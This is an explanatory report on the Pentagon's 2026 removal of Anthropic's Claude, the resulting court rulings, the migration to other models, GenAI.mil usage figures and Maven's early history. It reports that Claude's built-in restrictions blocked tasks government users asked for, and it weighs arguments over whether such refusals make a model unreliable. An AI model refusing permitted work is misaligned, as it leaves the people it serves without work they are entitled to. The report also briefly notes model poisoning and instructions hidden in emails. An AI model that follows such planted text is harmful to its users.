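On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House. The June wording is therefore not final, and the negotiators may have changed or dropped parts of it. The usual objection to relying on Congress is that it passes one large defence bill a year, often late, while suppliers release new models every few months.

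Judges are independent of the Pentagon and the companies, and they can rule on what "lawful" means. A federal judge has already overturned Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the public has seen the contract papers only because The Intercept sued for them. But neither case was about whether a particular use of a model was legal.

Such a case would be hard to bring. A person the military has tracked with a model's help probably doesn't know it, and courts usually dismiss claims from people who can't show harm. The government can often withhold evidence as a state secret, and judges tend to defer to it on military operations. NSPM-11 gives no one a right to sue over a breach of its rules. Courts also usually rule after the event, which can still be in time to affect a surveillance programme that runs for years but is too late to prevent an airstrike.

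## Why did the Pentagon remove Anthropic's models, and what did the removal involve?

The Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic would not drop its contract's limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the contract and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that its product endangers government systems. Contractors such as Palantir therefore also had to take Claude out of the software they supply to the military. The work took about seven months. One federal court has ruled against the designation, and another has upheld it under a different law.

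### The talks and the deadline

The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, Fortune reported (Mathews, 2026). Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, and officials familiar with its use said adoption was strong, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times (2026). Many staff also wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, which would have overridden both limits. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms. Anthropic had not agreed, and a senior official said the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with it, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*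 (2026) first reported.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from the later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as Fortune (2026) reported. Both descriptions are partly right. A ban on mass surveillance rules out a kind of programme in advance, without requiring Anthropic to approve individual missions. But someone has to decide whether a particular mission falls under the ban, and the two sides had already argued about that during an operation.

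On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic got the notice by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical" and no later than 2 September, 180 days after the order. Contractors had to report how much they relied on Anthropic and start winding down their use of its products.

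Hegseth had also announced on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That would cover, for example, an aircraft maker that uses Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic said he had no authority to do this, and the supply-chain laws are about what goes into the government's own systems. But firms that depend on military contracts have little reason to test the limits of such an order, and several defence technology companies stopped using Claude, according to Capital Brief.

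### Why the case went to two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies across the government a similar power. Section 3252 defines risk by what "an adversary" might do to a system, while the 2018 act covers what "any person" might do.

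Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon's actions under the two laws in separate courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. Anthropic went to the federal trial court for northern California to challenge the use of section 3252.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August without a trial. She ruled for Anthropic on every claim except the claim that President Trump had exceeded his authority. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA.

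The ruling reported in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) changed little in practice. The Pentagon could still ban the models because the designation under the 2018 act remained in force. A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that did not fully agree about the company.

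Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, accused Anthropic of suing in California to get a friendly court, though the company has its headquarters in San Francisco and so had an ordinary reason to file there. He also called the Washington case the more important one, and he was right that the ban now depended on the D.C. Circuit.

### How the majority read the law

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

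The head of an agency can exclude a supplier under the 2018 act only after finding in writing that exclusion is necessary to reduce supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The act defines the risk as the chance that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product at any stage from design to retirement. The person's aim must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the data on it. The full text is in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

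Anthropic argued that this language was about hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company with open contract terms was neither. The majority disagreed, saying the test was what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons. They gave the words their dictionary meanings, so that to "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" is to decline to allow it. On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the design to deny a use.

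They relied on three facts:

- Claude has built-in restrictions that block uses Anthropic objects to, as the company itself admits.
- More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing something that government users asked for.
- The two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas, so the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed.

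OpenAI's models refuse requests too, as Claude does. The argument over a live operation is more specific to Anthropic and probably the most damaging of the three. But it was about what the contract allowed, and the court did not need to find that Claude had failed anyone in that operation. The judges also believed that national security assessments called for "more deference" to the department, so they asked whether the Pentagon's conclusion had enough support, without having to decide whether they would have reached it themselves.

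### Due process and free speech

Anthropic also made two constitutional claims. One was that the Pentagon had denied it due process, meaning a fair procedure. The 2018 act normally requires an agency to warn a supplier and hear its answer before deciding, but the agency can delay these steps if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic before taking these steps, but the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to contest the decision.

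The urgency is questionable, since the military was using Claude in the war with Iran and gave itself six months to stop. The Pentagon could answer that removing a tool in the middle of a war is also dangerous. That explains the slow removal better than why the department couldn't hear from Anthropic before deciding.

Anthropic has publicly supported more regulation of AI, and its free speech claim was that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. A buyer may normally walk away from a supplier that won't accept its terms. Judge Lin had found that the same determination was retaliatory, so the two courts disagree about Hegseth's motive as well as about how far to trust an official who cites national security.

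### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act. If the act didn't authorise the exclusion, the exclusion was unlawful and the constitutional questions hardly mattered.

She used the majority's rules for reading statutes, along with the act's legislative history, and reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, Congress wanted to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", such as hiding a back door in a router. Anthropic had put its limits in a contract and argued about them openly.

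Henderson also reasoned that if "manipulate" does not require bad intent, as under the majority's definition, a contractor poses a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. This would include a supplier that only kept to its signed terms. She wrote that such a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation, because enforcing the restriction is itself the manipulation.

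Some of the wording supports the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, introducing an unwanted function, which suggests that the other items don't require malice. It also wrote "any person" instead of copying "an adversary" from the Pentagon's law. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and lawyers usually read a catch-all phrase as covering things similar to those listed before it. The majority's definition is also extremely wide, because every software company skilfully arranges its own product and nearly every licence restricts use in some way. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply-chain security, though the majority's is not far-fetched.

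### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's.

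In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and courts of appeals rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court, but the split panel and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances. Neither side had announced a settlement by early December, and the exclusion under the 2018 act was still in force.

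### Taking Claude out

Installing a different model is the easy part, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. Reworking what staff and contractors have built around the old one is harder. Suppose an analyst has written instructions for Claude to extract coordinates from a report and list them in a fixed format for a mapping program. Another model might put the longitude first, and the program would plot the points in the wrong country without crashing. Someone has to find every set of instructions like this, rewrite it, and test it again.

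The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting, used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. One source told Reuters in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers stood to lose the agents they had made to sift large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

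Many of the people who had to switch didn't want to. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career IT staff "hate this move" because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. The contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed the switch because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a deal before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". These people spoke anonymously in the first weeks, before anyone had used the replacements for long, so their accounts are better evidence of the immediate disruption than of any lasting effects.

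The migration started slowly. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products being used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

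On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported him saying that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The percentage could refer to systems, users or the amount of work, and the remaining 10% may well have included the hardest cases.

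The migration had probably finished by mid-October, though the Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed this. The best evidence comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the contractor Palantir, who said on television on 11 October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Palantir did much of the work and sells the ability to switch models, so he has good reason to describe the change as painless. The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

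### What the switch cost

No figure for the total cost appears to be public. It would include Palantir's engineering work, new security approvals, and the hours staff lost while they rebuilt their tools or did without them. The government may never count those hours. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots, told Reuters that replacing the models would be a "substantial cost" and "a loss of productivity".

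Saunders also said that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon took about seven months for nearly everything, but it had some advantages that an ordinary office lacks: the defence secretary wanted it done, Michael runs the board that can waive the department's rules, and the replacement companies already had contracts that the Pentagon could amend. The military could also keep using Claude while the work went on. A sudden cut-off in March, by the supplier or a court, would have been much harder to handle.

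The claim of "no operational impact" and the complaints about Excel can both be true. If an analyst takes a day to do something that used to take an hour, commanders may still get what they need, but the analyst has to put in the extra hours. Nobody has published a comparison of how long the same tasks took before, during and after the change.

Opinions of the replacements improved, according to officials. Michael, who was defending his own decision, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an old Claude, because AI companies release new models every few months and the Pentagon had little reason to install newer versions of a product it was removing. Still, Michael's account suggests that the contractor's ranking in March, with Claude far ahead, didn't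 hold for long.

The next switch should be easier. Sankar told an interviewer in late October that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute and had since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). Palantir still works with Anthropic. Easier swapping reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one model company, but not its dependence on Palantir.

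### Relying on one model

Michael has said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He was concerned about quality as well as politics. If the department's only model had fallen behind, troops would have been stuck with it. The May 2026 agreements with eight companies were meant to prevent this.

Relying on one company was an easy mistake to make. Claude arrived first and worked, and approving a second model for the same network would have meant paying for tests and computing power that nobody urgently needed. Staff then built their tools around Claude. Each new workflow made it more useful and more expensive to replace, and no single decision looked like a commitment to one company.

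Using several suppliers also means more testing, because an agency has to test each model separately and check that a workflow meant to run on any of three models works on all three. But a dispute with one company then causes only minor disruption. Having several suppliers won't help if they all refuse the same request, though in that case the refusal is probably worth a closer look.

### Two readings of the dispute

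The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic having done anything wrong. Commanders plan around equipment that they expect to work. A company that sells the army a truck has no say in where the army drives it, and nothing built into the truck restricts its use to certain journeys. A model trained to refuse some requests might decline a task for reasons its users can't predict, at a moment when they have no substitute ready. A contract whose limits are open to interpretation adds to the doubt, because the two sides may discover only during an operation that they read it differently.

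Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misled troops or ignored instructions. Every supplier poses this risk, including those that replaced Anthropic, and on an isolated network a poisoned model could arrive only as a new version.

All this is a good case for buying from someone else, but justifying the designation takes more. The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and told Palantir to use another model. It would probably reply that many contractors had built Claude into their products under agreements the Pentagon had not signed, and that renegotiating these one at a time would have been slow and might have missed some, while a single order covered them all. That reply has some force, but the department is such a powerful customer that most contractors would presumably have done what it asked.

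On the opposite reading, the Pentagon used a law against sabotage to punish a company for its position in a negotiation. Anthropic's limits were in the contract from the beginning. The Pentagon later sought different terms, and labelled the company a threat to national security when it refused. The label harms a supplier far more than losing a contract does, because other customers that want to sell to the military may drop the supplier too. Anthropic warns that other American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, whose industry sells to the government, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a means of coercion.

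A company with doubts about military uses could never sell to the Pentagon, or it could sign whatever terms the department offers and not disclose what its model can't safely do. The second would be worse for the military, which needs suppliers to disclose a model's weaknesses before it is in use.

The outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit case show how widely people shared the concern. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, 149 former judges and, in a personal capacity, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. One person, from the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. Such briefs don't show which side is right about the law.

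The record supports the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude better than it supports the risk designation. The department had a real disagreement with its supplier about a live operation, and it was entitled to look for a model with fewer conditions. But it kept using Claude in a war for months despite the supposed risk, and it replaced Claude with models whose developers also build them to refuse some requests.

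It is too early to know how much the designation deters other firms. Eight companies signed agreements for classified networks within two months, so it clearly didn't drive the industry away, and it may have made some of them more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. But any start-ups that decided not to bid wouldn't appear in announcements.

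## How many people in the US military use these models, and for what?

By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. An official estimated that about half a million of them used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). They use it mostly for paperwork. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the time the portal saves or the mistakes it causes, so the claims of greater efficiency rest on anecdotes.

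### The chatbots before GenAI.mil

In August 2023 the CDAO set up Task Force Lima to study the uses and risks of generative AI. Meanwhile, the military services built or bought their own tools. The Army had CamoGPT, and in June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the unclassified network. In its launch statement, AFRL called NIPRGPT a "critical bridge" for staff to use while commercial tools went through security checks.

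More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried the Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, within three months, and about 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end of the program, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Army blocked it in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was paying to develop something it could buy.

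When GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force moved the planned closure of NIPRGPT from 2026 to 31 December 2025, leaving users three weeks to switch. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that there was no export tool, that chat histories would be lost, and that uploaded files would not transfer automatically.

GenAI.mil's growth also looks smaller when compared with NIPRGPT's 700,000 users. Officials tend to compare the portal with the 80,000 people who used generative AI before it, as Emil Michael did in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The two older figures can both be right if 80,000 people used generative AI regularly and 700,000 had ever tried NIPRGPT. But GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users include everyone who has ever tried the portal, so the fair comparison is with the 700,000. GenAI.mil's total is about two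 and a half times that figure, compared with about 21 times the official baseline.

### The launch

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, 54 days after the order to do so, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) by Joshua Marcuse, who works for Google's public sector business. Many staff first heard of it from a pop-up on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered if someone had hacked their computers (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*).

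Hegseth sent a memo the same day. It described the portal as fit for sensitive unclassified information and suggested uses such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). At that point, staff had received no formal training and had few rules beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

Reactions to the portal varied widely. An infantry corporal used it to draft standard operating procedures for a whole company, found points in the output that the corporal had missed, and got praise from superiors. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit refused to use it until somebody explained which tasks it was for. Some experienced users were angry that it could do less than NIPRGPT. One defence official worried about a default setting that let Gemini draw on stored copies of web pages. Users could turn this off, but a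 beginner wouldn't know the setting existed or why it mattered.

DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that by early February every service except the Coast Guard had made GenAI.mil its main AI platform. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the portal, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

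### The official figures

GenAI.mil passed a million unique users in its first two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Growth then slowed. The total was 1.3 million in May, according to a LinkedIn post by Michael's office cited in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). CDAO (2026) counted 1.6 million in late June, and Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million a few days later in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

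| Date | Figure | What officials said it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | About 80,000 | Staff using generative AI | DefenseScoop |
| 2 February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 22 May | 1.3 million | Users | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
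| 26 June | Over 1.6 million | Staff who "have used" the portal | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Staff who "have used" the portal | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | Staff using it "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The total barely changed between early July and late September, even though the portal added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. Perhaps nearly everyone who was curious had already tried the portal, or James Mazol, the official who gave the September figures, may have been repeating a total from the summer.

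Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported a claim of more than two million users in a single week. That claim would be easier to explain if Mazol's total was out of date. If the total was current, the weekly figure must count something other than people. It might count visits, or add up the users of each model, which would count someone twice if they tried both Gemini and ChatGPT.

Michael's remark in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" added to the confusion. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported this as 1.5 million "daily users", which is very unlikely given the number of prompts (requests typed into the portal). CDO Magazine gives a total of just over 57 million prompts by 22 May, when GenAI.mil had been open for about 115 working days. Users therefore sent roughly half a million prompts on an average working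 day, so at most about half a million people could have used it that day, or about 100,000 if each sent five prompts.

Use was growing, so the rate in May was probably well above this average. But 1.5 million daily users would require a rate several times the average. Mazol's figure of half a million is much more believable for September, though it may still be somewhat high.

The sources also disagree about how many staff the Pentagon has, which affects the share who use the portal. Using Mazol's figure of 3 million, 57% of staff have tried it (1.7 million people) and 17% use it heavily (half a million). With Michael's 3.5 million, the shares fall to 49% and 14%. Marcuse says the 1.7 million are just over 42% of the "total defense population", which implies a total of about 4 million people, 12% of them heavy users. The three probably count contractors and reservists differently.

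### Compared with other American workers

By September 2026, 17% of Pentagon staff were using GenAI.mil nearly every day, and 57% had tried it. Marcuse argues that the department is ahead of most large private companies. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, analysed Gallup surveys from the end of 2025. In the private sector, 25% of employees used AI daily or several times a week, and 41% used it at least a few times a year. In the public sector, the shares were 21% and 43%. These figures support Marcuse's claim for the share of people who have tried AI, but not for heavy use.

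Even that much is uncertain, because the figures don't measure the same things. Gallup surveyed workers about their own habits, while Mazol gave an off-the-cuff estimate at a conference. Gallup's frequent users include people who use AI several times a week, whom Mazol's estimate leaves out. The Pentagon has published no weekly figure except the doubtful two million. Gallup asked about any AI tool, while the Pentagon's figure covers only one portal, leaving out, for example, Maven's more than 100,000 users. But the Pentagon's figures are about nine months newer, and AI use was growing in that time. The 57% also includes people who logged in only once, whom Gallup might not count as users.

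Usage also depends on the mix of jobs. Glassman doesn't expect everyone in the department to use the portal, because many employees are mechanics. Gallup's sample also includes many people who don't work at a desk, such as shop staff and nurses. Comparing military office workers with office workers elsewhere would be more informative, but the Pentagon hasn't published its figures by type of job.

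### Memos, agents and reports to Congress

In 2024 Michael Kanaan, then an official at the CDAO, predicted that AI would make its biggest difference in back offices, at least at first. That has been right for GenAI.mil. In its first weeks, staff used the portal for emails, memorandums, performance reviews, orders and award recommendations. Michael mentions job descriptions. A reservist used it for 60-day training plans and found the results acceptable but generic and short on military terminology. Marcuse says the portal had processed more than 11 million documents by August.

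Some routine documents, however, affect people's safety. Early users asked DefenseScoop whether a chatbot should fill in the risk assessment for a rifle range or analyse the weather for a drone flight, and who would be to blame if a mistake led to an injury. A general rule that the portal is for office work doesn't make clear whether a chatbot should fill in the rifle-range form, because the form looks like ordinary paperwork.

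Glassman said in April that staff had also built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, and the CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" by late June. Many of these are probably simpler than the word "agent" suggests. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who trains staff at a military personnel recovery agency, reviewed the agent-building tool in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* and described it as largely a way to customise a chatbot. The user writes instructions, uploads reference documents and saves the result. Schaeffer made an agent that wrote a news summary every morning but couldn't email it to anyone. The Pentagon hasn't said how many agents are still in use. People can make one in a few minutes and forget about it, so the total is a poor measure of how much work agents do.

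Officials' favourite example is drafting the reports that Congress requires from the department. Michael described someone loading the relevant papers into the portal and getting a draft in five hours, a job that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Glassman told a short-staffed team to use the portal for one such report, and a week later the team said the report was the best they had written in five years. Neither official named a report, and the team was judging its own work.

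The saving would be small for an organisation of this size, even if Michael's numbers held for every report. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, according to GAO data cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). Saving 195 hours on each would free about 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 130 full-time staff. Large savings would have to come from the emails and forms that millions of people write.

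### The classification pilot

In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, of AI software that helps decide how secret a piece of information is. The Air Force built the software, called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the trial succeeds, the software is to become the department's single reference for "original" classification decisions, which set the level of secrecy for new information. Only designated officials can make those decisions now (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

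The Air Force says that hundreds of officials currently classify information with outdated programs, make many errors and often choose too high a level. Overclassified documents can't reach allies or other units that need them. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with all this, but could also misclassify information faster than people do. An adversary could piece together a secret from many documents that are each harmless alone, and quicker declassification would give it more of them. A system that judges one document at a time would miss that risk. The Pentagon didn't say which AI models the trial would use.

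The trial could produce better evidence than anything from GenAI.mil so far if experienced officials classified the same documents without seeing the software's answers and the Pentagon counted the disagreements in each direction. Lawrence's account of the memorandum doesn't mention such a test.

### Does it save time?

The portal very likely saves some people some time, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much. The CDAO claims that staff have cut "many tasks from months to days", without naming the tasks or saying how it knows. A reserve officer named Hudgins told AFCEA, a military communications association, that administrative chores take two to three hours of an officer's day. That is a useful estimate of the time that could be saved, but it doesn't show how much the portal saves.

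Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compares measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. That comparison is fair for the whole department but much less convincing for a single task. The Pentagon could ask 40 staff officers to write the same kind of memo, give half of them access to GenAI.mil, time everyone, and have reviewers grade the memos without knowing who used it. An even easier test would have been to let some units start three months before others and compare them, but the department gave up that option when it opened the portal to the whole workforce on one day.

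Before-and-after stories are also hard to interpret because the Pentagon lost many experienced people in 2025 through its Deferred Resignation Program. Glassman said the losses put pressure on the remaining staff to use AI. A smaller team that still delivers its report may be using a good tool, but it may also be working longer hours or checking less carefully.

Errors are even harder to judge, because the Pentagon hasn't published an error rate for the portal or a count of documents that staff had to correct or withdraw. Several early users warned that the models make mistakes and that people must check everything. Rogelberg writes that it is still unclear whether the work is any good.

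### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

An official told DefenseScoop in September that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The comparison reflects the software connected to the model as well as the model's quality. If an officer has to turn 30 emailed survey replies into a table and send it to a commander, a commercial assistant connected to an inbox can find the replies, build the spreadsheet and attach it to a draft email. On GenAI.mil, the model might need only a minute for its part, but as Schaeffer described it in May, the officer had to find and upload the replies, copy the answer out as plain text, build the spreadsheet by hand and then write the email.

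Schaeffer also found that the portal didn't remember earlier conversations, often failed to produce formatted documents, and didn't let colleagues work together in the same chat. The Pentagon has since fixed some of the gaps users complained about.

| Gap | Earlier complaint | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None at launch | Courses for every model, though with a waiting list in June |
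| Choice of models | Only Gemini at launch | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok since 31 August |
| Old versions | Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived eight weeks late | Gemini 3.5 Flash arrived on the day of its public release in May |
| Policy documents | In a separate search tool | More than 50,000 documents in trial use on the portal since June |
| Links to other software (API) | None at launch | Available by May but unreliable, and an official still complained in September that there was none |
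| Email | No connection in May | Still no connection in September |
| Spreadsheets and memory of past chats | Missing in May | No fix announced |

The disagreement over the API may have arisen because the Pentagon opened it to only some developers, or because the official tried it, saw it fail and gave up. ChatGPT's arrival may have eased the memory problem a little, because it came with "projects", which keep the files and chats for one task together. Vincent reports that it also came with custom versions of the chatbot for repeated jobs such as travel forms.

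Most of the remaining gaps are hard to close. The portal can offer everyone a new model without touching anyone's data, but connecting a model to email exposes it to any instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. Security officials have good reason to be slow to allow this, but until they do, the portal will suit people who write from scratch much better than people who work through a queue of messages. Some of the second group may be tempted to paste official work into a chatbot at home, which is also a security risk.

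### Training and managers

Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training. That was about 3% of those who had used the portal, and there was still a waiting list, so a shortage of places limited numbers as much as a lack of interest did. A Pentagon task force led by two captains has also placed technical specialists with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps to build AI into their daily work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). Sending specialists is probably the best way to reach people like the Air Force leader who wanted to know what the tool was for, but it is slow because someone has to learn how each unit works.

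Immediate superiors may influence AI use more than Hegseth's posters do. The infantry corporal compared older leaders to teachers who forbid pupils to cite Wikipedia. Makridis found that, in public-sector organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers actively support it use it frequently, compared with 37% of those whose managers give little support. Some of that gap may exist because managers are more likely to encourage AI in offices where it is obviously useful. Still, a sergeant who thinks using AI to write reviews is cheating can easily undo the effect of a memo from the defence secretary.

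### The shortage of computing power

Every prompt takes up time on expensive chips, and an agent that works through ten steps takes up much more than a single question. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September that the spread of AI into every product "scares me", mainly because there isn't enough capacity to run it. Users may already notice the shortage, as Schaeffer found the portal slower than commercial chatbots, and its speed seemed to depend on how many people were using it.

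The Pentagon has asked Congress for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for a programme called AI Arsenal, which would pay for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Michael says the department can't simply rent this capacity, because classified work needs its own isolated data centres. He also worries that local opposition to new data centres will hold back construction across the country.

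Marcuse wants the Pentagon to find secure ways to use ordinary commercial data centres instead of relying on government-only ones. Google would profit from that, but the argument has some merit for unclassified work, where separate buildings add cost and delay. It is weaker for classified networks, and the change wouldn't end the shortage anywhere, because commercial providers are short of capacity too. The military would compete with their other customers for the same chips.

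Stanley's proposal to match the size of the model to the job would help, but it conflicts with the order that everyone use AI every day. If all 3 million staff used the portal as much as today's half a million heavy users do, it would need about six times the computing power those users need.

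## How did the Maven system become widely used?

Palantir's Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It spread mainly because soldiers tested it early, with its developers beside them, and because generals who liked it took it to their next commands. There is fairly good evidence that it speeds up targeting, but very little on whether it makes targeting more accurate.

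### Labelling drone video

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to watch it first. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration, the software put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. It was crude, but it impressed Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. This account comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

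Work wanted the software in the field by the end of the year, and the team got it to special operations forces in Somalia in time. The operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. The software's detections were still wrong more than half the time.

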